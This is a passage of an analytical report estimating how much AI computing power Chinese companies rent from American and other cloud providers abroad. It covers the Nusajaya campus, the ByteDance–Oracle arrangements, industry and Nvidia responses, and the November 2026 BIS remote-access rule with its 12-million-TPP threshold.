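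Epoch AI combined satellite and drone images with a model of the cooling equipment, DayOne's own statements and information about which chips were available at the time. It left out three older buildings on the campus because, according to reports, the second phase was the first in the region that could support large-scale AI computing. The second phase has ten buildings, which opened in stages:

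| Date | Buildings in operation | Power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per added megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 1–2 | 50 | 34,000 | 680 |
| January 2026 | 1–6 | 240 | 282,000 | About 1,300 |
| October 2026 | 1–10 | 473 | 584,000 | About 1,300 |

The last column, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, shows how much the estimate of computing power depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI believes that the campus uses H100s and B300s, a newer Blackwell chip. The jump from 680 to 1,300 suggests that Epoch AI assumed H100s in the first two buildings and B300s in the rest. If all ten buildings contained H100s, 473 megawatts would support only about 320,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images can't show which chips are inside the buildings.

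The October figure is also partly a forecast. The latest satellite image listed for the site dates from 27 March. In early April, buildings 7 to 10 looked mostly complete but still had construction work at the edges. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and another three to bring them to full capacity, and then counted them as operational. Those four buildings account for just over half of the 584,000.

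DayOne said at the end of January that 390 megawatts were in service in Johor. This gives some support to Epoch AI's estimate of 240 megawatts for the first six buildings but doesn't confirm it, because the total includes the older buildings and a second campus called Kempas.

There is good evidence that Nusajaya is one of the largest AI sites in the region. The estimated number of chips could easily be off by a third, and the estimate does not show how heavily they are used.

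### Who owns and uses the chips at Nusajaya?

Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. The servers belong to DayOne's tenants or to companies that supply those tenants. In June 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues expected most of DayOne's capacity to serve ByteDance and Oracle, and expected DayOne to gain a second large Western customer soon.

That leaves several possibilities for any given server at Nusajaya:

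- Oracle owns it and rents it to ByteDance.
- Oracle owns it and rents it to someone else, who may not be Chinese.
- Another cloud company owns it and rents it to ByteDance, perhaps in space that ByteDance leases from DayOne.
- It belongs to another tenant and has nothing to do with either company.

Only the first situation would count as ByteDance renting from an American provider. The power supply, cooling equipment and satellite pictures would look the same in all four, so they don't justify crediting the whole campus to either Oracle or ByteDance. The campus could add anywhere from nothing to the American total, if Oracle has no chips there, to 584,000 H100-equivalents, if Oracle owns every chip and rents them all to ByteDance.

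Better information about who owns the chips would help, but it would not show who rents them. Epoch AI's data on AI chip ownership attributes rented computing power to the cloud company, not the customer. Even if Epoch AI learned that Oracle owned the chips at Nusajaya, ByteDance would not appear in that data.

Ontiveros and colleagues believed that ByteDance and Oracle's largest joint cluster would reach 600 to 700 megawatts by mid-2026, and possibly two gigawatts by 2028. At the ratios from Nusajaya, 600 to 700 megawatts would correspond to about 410,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were H100s, or 780,000 to 910,000 if they were B300s.

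These numbers are too uncertain to put in the table. The power figure is a forecast from 2025, and the analysts called the site a "co-cluster", so it is unclear how much of it ByteDance rents from Oracle. The site may also overlap with Nusajaya, in which case adding the two estimates would count the same chips twice.

Oracle's accounts put a loose upper limit on how many chips ByteDance rented from it. If Oracle treats the ByteDance group as one customer, ByteDance paid it less than about $6.7 billion in the year to May 2026. At the $1.60 per GPU-hour implied by Tencent's lease, that would rent about 480,000 chips for the year. The maximum is probably lower, since the newest chips usually cost more and some of the money may have paid for ordinary hosting. The accounts are therefore consistent with ByteDance renting several hundred thousand chips from Oracle that year, but not a million on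 anything like normal terms.

### Rentals from companies that are not American

The number of chips is often better documented when the provider comes from another country. Four deals with reported counts are useful for comparison:

| Customer | Provider and location | Chips | H100-equivalents | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | Planned in March 2026 |
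| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | Deal reported |
| INF Tech | A data centre in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | About 5,750, if B200s | In use |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | Over 5,000 | Nscale supplied the chips |

The biggest of these involves Aolani Cloud, a Singapore-based company that operates in Malaysia. Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* reports that Aolani would buy the hardware for more than $2.5 billion and give ByteDance access, although the headline names ByteDance as the buyer. Aolani said its customers don't own the chips or have any claim on them, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

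Accounts of the deal differ on the quantity. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) describes about 500 Blackwell GPUs comprising 36,000 B200s, although each B200 is itself a Blackwell GPU. The order was probably for 500 systems with 72 chips each, since Nvidia sells a system of that size and 500 times 72 is 36,000. The $2.5 billion cost also fits the larger number, since it comes to about $69,000 per chip with its share of the server, compared with $5 million each for 500 single GPUs.

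Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. When the deal became public, Aolani was operating about $100 million worth of hardware. The March reports described a planned expansion that would have increased that roughly 25 times. Aolani told Reuters that ByteDance would be one of many customers, so some of the 36,000 chips may have been meant for others. Even so, the deal shows that ByteDance does not need an American provider to rent at this scale.

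INF Tech's rental is much smaller, and the company uses the chips for AI systems in finance and science. Tan considers 2,300 Blackwells enough to fine-tune a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That holds only for training runs much larger than 10^25 operations. If the chips are B200s, they could complete a run of that size in under two months by the same rule of thumb as before.

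Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. They said that offshore training had increased steadily since that April, when the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. The article, which The Irish Times republished as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, doesn't give the number of chips. It reports that Chinese companies typically lease capacity in data centres that non-Chinese companies own and operate. Although this is strong evidence that the two companies trained models abroad, it is weak evidence about any American provider, because the data centres could belong to Oracle or to a Singaporean neocloud.

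The Financial Times also found that Chinese companies still do some of their AI work in China. The AI developer DeepSeek trained its models there on Nvidia chips it had bought before the export bans. Chinese companies are not allowed to take private data out of the country, so they have to customise models for local clients inside China. They also increasingly used Chinese chips to run finished models. Alibaba and ByteDance used Southeast Asian data centres both to train models and to serve customers outside China, so some of the capacity they rent abroad has little to do with developing new models.

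In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official gave no quantities and did not identify an American provider, so the case does not help measure how much computing power was rented from US providers.

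Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Megaspeed is not a US provider, and its purchases would also be a poor guide to how much computing power it rented out, because any chips it secretly passed on would no longer be in its rental fleet.

### Estimates of all Chinese rental abroad

Three estimates from 2026 try to cover the whole market:

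| Estimate | Published | Chinese rental abroad, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Spring 2026 | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| King | May 2026 | Probably about 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | 1.0 million at the end of 2026 | |

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips inside China. Rented capacity abroad made up the largest share, followed by Chinese-made chips at 904,000, and legally imported and smuggled chips at about 450,000 each.

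The rental figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. The author gave each project a range of possible sizes, and a computer repeatedly picked random values from those ranges and added them up. The ranges covered clusters that Chinese companies use in Southeast Asia, as well as American, European and other Asian data centres. INF Tech's range was narrow because its chip count is known. The simulation then multiplied the total by an uncertain factor to allow for undiscovered rentals.

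Deals with reported GPU counts account for only a small part of that total. The four non-American rentals above add up to about 138,000 H100-equivalents, including 90,000 from Aolani's planned cluster. Most of the estimate must therefore come from projects whose size analysts have inferred. ChinaTalk calls the ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor the biggest variable in the calculation.

New reports can also change the results of this kind of simulation. ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after reports of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. A report of one large rental could change the rental estimate just as much.

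In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models. The result was also about 2.8 million, and the two authors compared their estimates only after they had finished. The agreement is encouraging but may be luck. Corvino assumed that 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment, and changing that assumption by one percentage point moves the answer by about 186,000. An error of five or six points would move it by about as much as the entire rental estimate. The check also covers only the overall total, so it doesn't show how much of that total is rented.

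Chinese companies seem able to use the rented chips for large-scale training, and the Financial Times' sources described such training in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that this is possible because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the constant exchange of data during training takes place inside the data centre.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimated limits on the amount rather than a best guess. "US compute" here means American-designed chips, whoever owns them. King started from Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies without cloud services left 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that cloud companies had set aside for leading American AI developers left 11 million. After examining Nvidia's remaining customers, King concluded that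 about 9 million were available for anyone to rent.

That upper limit is how much Chinese customers could have rented if nobody else had wanted the chips, so it is weak evidence of how much they did rent. The lower limit of 670,000 comes from press reports, company announcements and earnings calls. King thinks the real number is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. But reporters have certainly missed some rentals, which is a reason to expect a somewhat higher number.

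The most recent estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site, summarises the Wall Street Journal's report of it. The institute expected Chinese AI companies to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, including about 1.0 million rented abroad. If the trend before the November rule had continued, rentals would have grown to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) gives the same two rental figures, citing the South China Morning Post, and presumably describes the same estimate.

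The institute and ChinaTalk both put the rented computing power at about a million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that this is more than a third of China's computing power, while the institute estimates about 24%, mainly because it expects China to have many more chips in total. The share must be much higher for some developers. Moonshot, for instance, expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to computing power abroad, according to 정.

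### The American providers' share

None of these published figures covers only rentals from American companies. ChinaTalk's simulation includes a range for American data centres, but it counts the ByteDance–Oracle cluster separately, as a project in Johor, even though Oracle is American. Its categories mix location and customer, so adding up the ones labelled American would leave out what may be the largest rental from an American company. King's lower limit combines American and foreign providers.

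ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. King is not aware of any provider that gives this figure to the US government. The providers may not have an accurate number, since customers can buy through resellers or shell companies and, as Tan notes, spread a large job over several clusters.

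Trade statistics don't show how much computing power Chinese entities rented from US providers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) used them to look for smuggled AI servers, which appear in China's import figures after passing through countries such as Malaysia. Its figures exclude chips that Malaysian companies buy and rent out remotely, because those chips never enter China. The paper also notes that Chinese companies may legally build their own data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Alibaba and Tencent once considered doing.

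American companies have enough chips to supply these rentals. King attributes about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 to the main US-headquartered cloud providers. If those providers supplied all 670,000 H100-equivalents in King's lower limit, Chinese customers would be using about 4% of the providers' chips. A share that small could easily go unnoticed in a company's published accounts.

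The total depends mostly on how much computing power ByteDance rents from Oracle in Southeast Asia. If it rents several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, US providers could account for half of all Chinese rental abroad. If Oracle's chips there mainly serve other customers, the US share could be below a tenth, because the known AWS purchases are tiny and no figures exist for Google or Microsoft. The first possibility is more likely, given what Ontiveros and colleagues found about ByteDance's place among Oracle's customers, but the evidence for it is a single research firm's inference.

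## How did the cloud providers and Nvidia respond?

When journalists asked about Chinese customers, the large American cloud providers mostly said they obeyed the law, or didn't answer. As far as outsiders know, none of them gave up a GPU rental to a Chinese company until Oracle reportedly cancelled its lease with Tencent in autumn 2026, under pressure from Washington. Two small American companies had turned down such business more than two years earlier, although it was legal. In 2026 Nvidia reportedly began to limit how much business its customers could do with Chinese companies, but its conditions matter mainly to neoclouds.

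### What Amazon said and what it changed

Amazon gave the fullest answers. An AWS spokesperson told Reuters in August 2024 that the company complied with all US laws that apply to its services "inside and outside of China", as Baptista and colleagues reported in their article on the tenders. Under BIS's published reading of the rules, renting A100s and H100s to Shenzhen University would have been legal, but the spokesperson didn't say whether the university ever used them. AWS discussed a customer's actual use only in the case of the Fujian college, where it denied that restricted chips were involved.

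Amazon openly advertised to Chinese customers until Reuters contacted the company. In May 2024, Chu Ruisong, the president of AWS Greater China, told a conference in Shanghai that customers could use Claude 3 through Bedrock, AWS's service for renting access to AI models. Chinese-language posts invited developers to try "world-class AI models" and named a Chinese games company, Source Technology, as a client using Claude. Two former executives told Reuters that Amazon had sales teams dedicated to Chinese clients, in China and overseas.

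After Reuters asked for comment, Amazon added a note to dozens of these posts warning that its cloud regions in China lacked some of the services. It also deleted a few advertisements, including the one that named Source Technology, without explaining why.

There is no evidence that these edits to the advertising changed what Chinese customers could buy. The note concerned AWS's services inside China, but the state-backed chip-design centre in the tenders had bought an overseas account. The one deleted post that Reuters described was about an AI model, not GPUs. The edits would presumably not have stopped a university in Shenzhen from renting H100s in Tokyo.

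The spokesperson also said that Anthropic's licence prohibits access to Claude from China, including through Bedrock. Anthropic confirmed this, but said at the time that a Chinese company's subsidiary in a supported region could use Claude. Source Technology may therefore have been a legitimate customer. Anthropic was restricting by contract something that the law allowed. Nvidia could have tried to restrict the rental of its chips in the same way, but there is no sign that it did so in 2024. It declined to comment on any of the deals in the tenders.

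Amazon Web Services (AWS) did not respond on the record when the Associated Press (AP) asked about Chinese use of American clouds, according to AP's *U.S. Government Helped U.S. Firms Sell Tech Used for Surveillance in China* (2025).

### Microsoft, Google and Oracle

Microsoft did not respond to Reuters about the tenders for OpenAI models on Azure. OpenAI had told Reuters that the Azure version of its models operates under Microsoft's policies, so Microsoft was best placed to explain how Sichuan University could buy 40 million tokens. Microsoft did answer AP in 2025, but it reportedly denied serving the surveillance company Hikvision. As far as the reporting shows, Microsoft has not said publicly whether the Azure sales that The Information described in July 2024 led to any GPU rentals.

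Google was reportedly confident that its services complied with export controls, though this is known only at second hand. Amazon gave the same defence, which was probably correct. Google's sales team also reportedly approached a Chinese start-up to offer it H100s, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had doubts about the law.

Oracle has said little in public about its Chinese customers apart from the warnings in its filings, although it has probably done the most business with them.

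Oracle's cancellation of its lease with Tencent is the only known case of a large American provider abandoning a Chinese GPU deal. The news came nearly two weeks before BIS released its rule on remote access. If the report is right, US officials persuaded Oracle to drop a $7 billion contract without first publishing a rule against it. Oracle may also have expected the rule and preferred to get out early.

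### The two companies that said no

Two small American cloud providers turned away ByteDance and China Telecom because renting them H100 servers "seemed to go against the spirit of U.S. chip restrictions", according to a report by The Information that Engadget quotes. Engadget does not name the two providers or say how many chips the Chinese customers wanted.

The refusals show that providers could choose whether to serve Chinese companies such as ByteDance. Under the same rules, Google's staff sought out a Chinese AI developer, Oracle accepted ByteDance as a customer, and two smaller companies declined. The refusals also suggest that some people in the industry saw a conflict between these rentals and the purpose of the chip controls.

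Commercial risk, as well as principle, could explain why the two companies responded differently. A small provider has reason to be careful with a customer the size of ByteDance, which could rent most of its chips and then leave if the US government changed the rules. Oracle could absorb that risk much more easily.

The refusals also achieved little in ByteDance's case, because it rented from Oracle instead. Voluntary refusals are a weak way to keep computing power from anyone, since a provider that declines a legal contract loses revenue that a competitor can take. China Telecom may have been less successful than ByteDance, since no report describes it finding another American supplier.

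A provider can use its discretion only if it knows who the customer is. ByteDance and China Telecom evidently negotiated under their own names, but Shenzhen University bought through Yunda Technology, and AWS may have known only about the reseller. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report some of the AI models those customers trained. Most cloud providers disapproved, according to the department, which said they were concerned that "the burden of additional requirements might outweigh the intended benefit". AWS told Reuters only that it knew new regulations were under consideration and complied with the law wherever it operated.

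Cost is a reasonable objection to checking a very large number of small accounts, but it is harder to accept when a customer wants thousands of H100s, because checking who is behind the order would cost very little compared with the contract. The providers' main defence, that they followed the rules, is less persuasive because the industry also resisted a rule requiring it to identify its customers.

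### Four failed attempts in Congress

Members of Congress tried and failed four times between September 2024 and September 2025 to close the gap that allowed cloud rentals. AP found from disclosure reports that the proposals had drawn more than 100 lobbyists from technology companies and their trade associations.

AP does not name the companies or associations that lobbied on these four proposals. It quotes a filing in which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, warned of slower business and lost customers, but that filing concerned a different draft rule, on surveillance technology and on sales to military and intelligence agencies. AP's findings are therefore not evidence that Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle lobbied against the cloud proposals, although it would be surprising if none of them had.

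The number of lobbyists is also a rough measure. American lobbyists have to disclose which bills they worked on, but not which side they took or how much time they spent. Some of the 100 may have followed a cloud proposal only because it was part of a larger bill. AP's other figure, hundreds of millions of dollars in lobbying, isn't the cost of defeating the cloud proposals, because it covers two decades and includes lobbyists who worked on many issues besides trade with China.

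Two members of Congress quoted by AP, Republican Chris Smith and Democrat Ron Wyden, blame the money and influence of technology companies for the lack of progress on China controls in general. Tan suggests another possible reason, that the government saw some advantage in leaving the gap open. Chinese customers on American clouds bring in revenue and may reveal what they are working on, and Washington can threaten to cut them off later. Foreign governments were also wary of giving the United States more power over data centres on their soil.

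Lobbying probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much. Most bills in Congress fail anyway, and the House has twice passed a bill on remote access despite the industry's opposition.

### The industry's case

The argument about lost business is partly convincing, because if American clouds had to turn ByteDance away, it could rent from Aolani in Malaysia or Nscale in Norway, as it already has. A ban on American providers alone would send revenue abroad and leave Chinese companies with nearly as much computing power as before. The biggest American cloud companies are also investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tan.

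But Aolani and Nscale also use Nvidia chips. The argument is much weaker against a rule that applies to the chips, whatever the nationality of the company renting them out. Opponents of such a rule argue that data centres would have to investigate their customers, which raises costs, and that foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid this. Tan takes the risk of a switch seriously in the long term but notes that Chinese manufacturers currently have a severe shortage of AI chips for export. A Malaysian data centre that wanted to replace 10,000 B200s with Chinese chips this year might not find enough of them.

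Nvidia also told AP that bans on American computing only help foreign competitors, and it contends that developers who work on its chips become tied to American technology. Supporters of cloud controls reply that the same chips help Chinese developers catch up and take customers from American AI companies. Both effects can occur at once. Moonshot expects each major model to take about twice as long to produce without foreign computing power, which suggests that it both depends on American chips and gains a lot from them.

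The other main argument is that American intelligence agencies can learn from what Chinese customers run on American clouds. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the United States. A provider usually tells customers that it does not monitor what they run, but Tan writes that it has the technical ability to do so. If ByteDance trains a model on Oracle's machines, US agencies might learn how large the model is and how well it works. That would be harder if ByteDance used chips in a data centre in China.

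Unsurprisingly, nobody has published evidence that renting chips to Chinese companies has produced useful intelligence, and Tan treats its value as an open question. If Chinese companies choose data centres partly to avoid American surveillance, as Tan suspects, they will keep their most sensitive work off American clouds, leaving the work that US agencies least need to see. The intelligence argument is probably strongest for large commercial customers, who may accept some surveillance to get 100,000 chips.

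### Nvidia's conditions in 2026

Nvidia cut off one customer, Megaspeed, before it set any general limit. In June 2025 it put the Singapore company, which US officials suspect of diverting chips to China, on its "no sell" list. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, according to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

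The general limit became public on 3 November 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, writes that the newspaper's sources were five people familiar with the matter. The limit applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales force and regional teams passed it on verbally.

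Five sources are good evidence that Nvidia gave such instructions, but because the instructions were unwritten, many details are unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that cloud companies now have to track their Chinese share. They may not all calculate it the same way, since the Financial Times described a share of services and a later account describes a share of GPUs. A company that rents its newest chips to ByteDance and its old ones to everyone else could be within the limit by one measure and over it by the other.

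Nvidia's 49% limit could constrain neoclouds such as Nscale, which earned 73% of its 2025 revenue from ByteDance's subsidiary Spring. Nscale could keep that contract, but it would need many more customers elsewhere before signing another like it. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the reaction among foreign cloud providers as "It will definitely hurt business."

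Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the limit publicly. It said US policy had long encouraged cloud services to use American infrastructure and win customers in every region of the world, according to InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report. That argument for selling widely seems at odds with an instruction to sell less to Chinese companies. The 49% limit may have been a compromise, since it still allowed a neocloud to do nearly half its business with them.

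On 26 November CNBC reported that some companies that sell Nvidia's chips had gone further and were refusing to supply neoclouds if any of the computing power would go to Chinese companies. CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter, and the refusals followed the new BIS rule, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Morrison Foerster explains that under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above the threshold. Sellers have a good reason to be strict, because refusing every neocloud with Chinese customers is simpler than calculating how much each customer uses.

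Nvidia also began to demand that neoclouds list their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to The Information and adds that Nvidia declined to comment. Nvidia could use such a list to check for itself how much of a neocloud's business comes from Chinese customers, at least where the customers use their real names.

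### Do these conditions bind American clouds?

None of the conditions is a law. They work because neoclouds need Nvidia's chips and demand exceeds supply.

| Condition | Who must meet it | Chinese business allowed | Likely effect on AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's limit | Cloud customers worldwide, for new contracts | Up to 49% | Very small |
| Sellers' refusal | Neoclouds | None | None, as reported |
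| Nvidia's customer lists | Neoclouds | No figure reported | None, as reported |

Nvidia's limit applies to customers everywhere, including American companies, but the largest of these are far below it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese entities rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad. Even if the main American providers had supplied all of them, this would have used only around 6% of their chips.

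Oracle probably has the highest Chinese share of the four, and it would also pass easily. ByteDance accounted for less than a tenth of Oracle's revenue in the year to May 2026, if Oracle counts the group as one customer. Tencent's lease would have added about $1.4 billion a year, or another 2%. Oracle could fail if Nvidia looked only at its cloud business, or at one region such as Southeast Asia, but the reports don't mention a regional test.

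The reported conditions make no exception for neoclouds based in the United States, so a small provider in Texas with one Chinese customer could lose access to new chips while Oracle kept its access and ByteDance as a customer. Nvidia has less power over the largest cloud companies, which are among its most important customers.

The conditions and the BIS rule are already affecting the market, though their effects can't be separated. Stan reports that by late November, sellers were offering thousands of B300s, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian data centres were looking for American customers, and the price of renting a B300 had fallen by about 7% in a month.

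The views of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle on the new rule are less clear. They have until 19 January 2027 to submit comments to BIS, and Morrison Foerster advises cloud companies to consider raising their concerns directly or through trade associations.

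## How did the US government respond, and would its 2026 rule cover these cases?

The US government was considering limits on Chinese companies' use of US cloud services in 2023, but it did not restrict the rental of advanced GPUs until November 2026. The new rule covers large rentals abroad, such as the capacity that Oracle reportedly provides to ByteDance in Malaysia, but not purchases as small as Shenzhen University's. It almost certainly does not cover chips inside the United States either, so ByteDance's reported rental of H100s there in 2024 would still not need an export licence.

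### Three years of proposals

In mid-2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Biden administration was considering restrictions on cloud services. Providers such as Amazon and Microsoft would have needed government permission to serve Chinese companies that used their platforms to train AI models (Chan, 2023, *Biden administration reportedly plans to curb Chinese companies’ access*). When BIS revised the chip rules that October, it only asked for comments on the subject.

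In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a milder rule that would have required American providers to check and report on their foreign customers. The government would have learned who was renting, but the rule would not have stopped any rentals. The department does not appear to have issued a final version.

Tan notes that the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS issued in January 2025 but never enforced, also included limited cloud restrictions.

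Congress also worked on the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine "exports" to include remote access to computing power. According to Tan, the bill would reach data centres inside the United States as well as foreign ones. The bill itself would not prohibit any rental, because BIS would first have to write regulations. The House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, then passed a revised bill by 369 to 22 in January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by early August, according to Stanciuc, and there is no sign that it has since.

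That month, Bloomberg reported that BIS's enforcement arm was reviewing how Chinese AI companies got access to Nvidia chips abroad. The review began a few days after the White House official accused Moonshot. BIS staff were compiling one list of countries with black markets that send chips to China, and another of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement team because remote use was legal. Stanciuc adds that the Commerce Department had shelved its own draft rules, including one that would have curbed sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

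The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 16 November, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS skipped the usual round of public comment beforehand, so the rule took effect three days after its release.

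### What triggers a licence?

Stanciuc had pointed out in August that BIS's powers concern the movement of goods, which made it doubtful that the agency could regulate cloud contracts at all. The November rule gets around this by regulating the chips. It does not declare cloud access an export, as Robinson (2026), in *Commerce makes overseas data centers answer for who rents their advanced chips*, explains. A supplier needs a licence when all of the following are true:

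- The item is an advanced GPU, a computer that contains one, or certain related software or technology.
- The supplier is exporting it, re-exporting it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a foreign country.
- The item is going to a data centre that provides, or plans to provide, more than 12 million units of TPP to or for Chinese-headquartered companies.
- The supplier knows this.

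The rule applies the same headquarters test as the 2023 controls, so it treats renting through a Singapore subsidiary, as ByteDance did from Nscale, the same as renting directly.

Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a supplier cannot avoid having it by deliberately not asking. BIS expects suppliers to obtain the results of a data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the Chinese customers unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

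The words "to or for" extend the rule to intermediaries. Suppose a Singapore company with no Chinese owner rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and uses them to train a model for ByteDance. The data centre's direct customer is Singaporean, but the computing is for ByteDance, so the chips need a licence if the supplier knows about the arrangement. Robinson writes that the same applies if the Singapore company takes part in ByteDance's training or provides ByteDance with models.

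A data centre can also come under the rule after its chips have arrived. If it buys GPUs to serve Malaysian banks and later rents them to Tencent, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who took no part in the purchase.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the rule's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

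### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The deadline is 17 February 2027, counting from 19 November 2026. BIS says those that miss it will "face future export restrictions".

That is an odd penalty for operating without a required licence, and it probably reflects the limits of BIS's powers. When a data centre keeps serving the same customer with the same chips, the chips don't move and their use doesn't change, so it is hard to identify an export or transfer that BIS could punish. But BIS can refuse the data centre its next shipment. That would seriously hurt a cloud company that needs new Nvidia chips every year, but would matter little to one that is about to leave the business.

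The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products an online shop displays or which posts a social media user sees. BIS considers these less dangerous than training advanced models. ByteDance could benefit more than almost any other Chinese company, because recommending videos is TikTok's core business. But the GPUs used to train a recommender can also train a language model, so providers that do not monitor their customers' work may have to start checking or rely on ByteDance's word.

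### The separate requirement for five countries

Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced GPUs to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Companies with American headquarters do not need this licence for their own data centres, provided the exporter files monthly reports. This exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so Oracle still cannot rent to whomever it likes, although news summaries that describe American companies as exempt could give that impression.

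| | Data-centre requirement | Five-country requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are going | Any foreign country | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |
| What matters | Computing power for Chinese-headquartered companies | The destination |
| Minimum amount | More than 12 million TPP | None |
| American-headquartered recipients | Covered | Exempt, with monthly reports |

Oracle can therefore send B200s to its own site in Johor for a Malaysian customer without either licence, but it needs the data-centre licence if it knows the site will provide ByteDance with computing power above the threshold.

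### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

TPP is a chip's peak speed times the bit length of its operations, so an H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, but those apply only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip, and BIS does not count this speedup. In the rule, "aggregate TPP" is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved.

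| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 servers with eight GPUs |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers with eight GPUs |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 servers with eight GPUs |
| B200, faster version in Nvidia's 72-GPU systems | 40,000 | 301 | 5 systems |

The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can rent at one time, but not for how long. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s for years without a licence. At the $1.60 per GPU-hour implied by Tencent's lease, that would cost about $10.5 million a year. A training run of 10^25 operations, which takes 10,000 H100s about a month, would take 750 of them a little over 13 months. That is too slow for a company trying to keep up with the leading American developers, but 750 H100s is still a lot of computing power for a start-up or a university.

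A customer might also try to rent 750 H100s in each of several data centres. The rule addresses this by adding up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough for data centres to count as linked. A customer renting from unconnected companies in different countries might stay below the threshold at each one, but could not easily combine the chips for a single training run.

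It is less clear how to count several small customers. BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "companies" headquartered in China in one place and for "an entity" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building, the total is above the threshold but no single customer is. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating Chinese customers' computing power from the rest, and calls the method of adding it up a key issue for public comments.

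### Applying the threshold to the reported cases

The reported cases vary widely on this scale. The table assumes that each customer's chips are in one data centre or a linked group, and that INF Tech's Blackwell chips are B200s.

| Case | Chips | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
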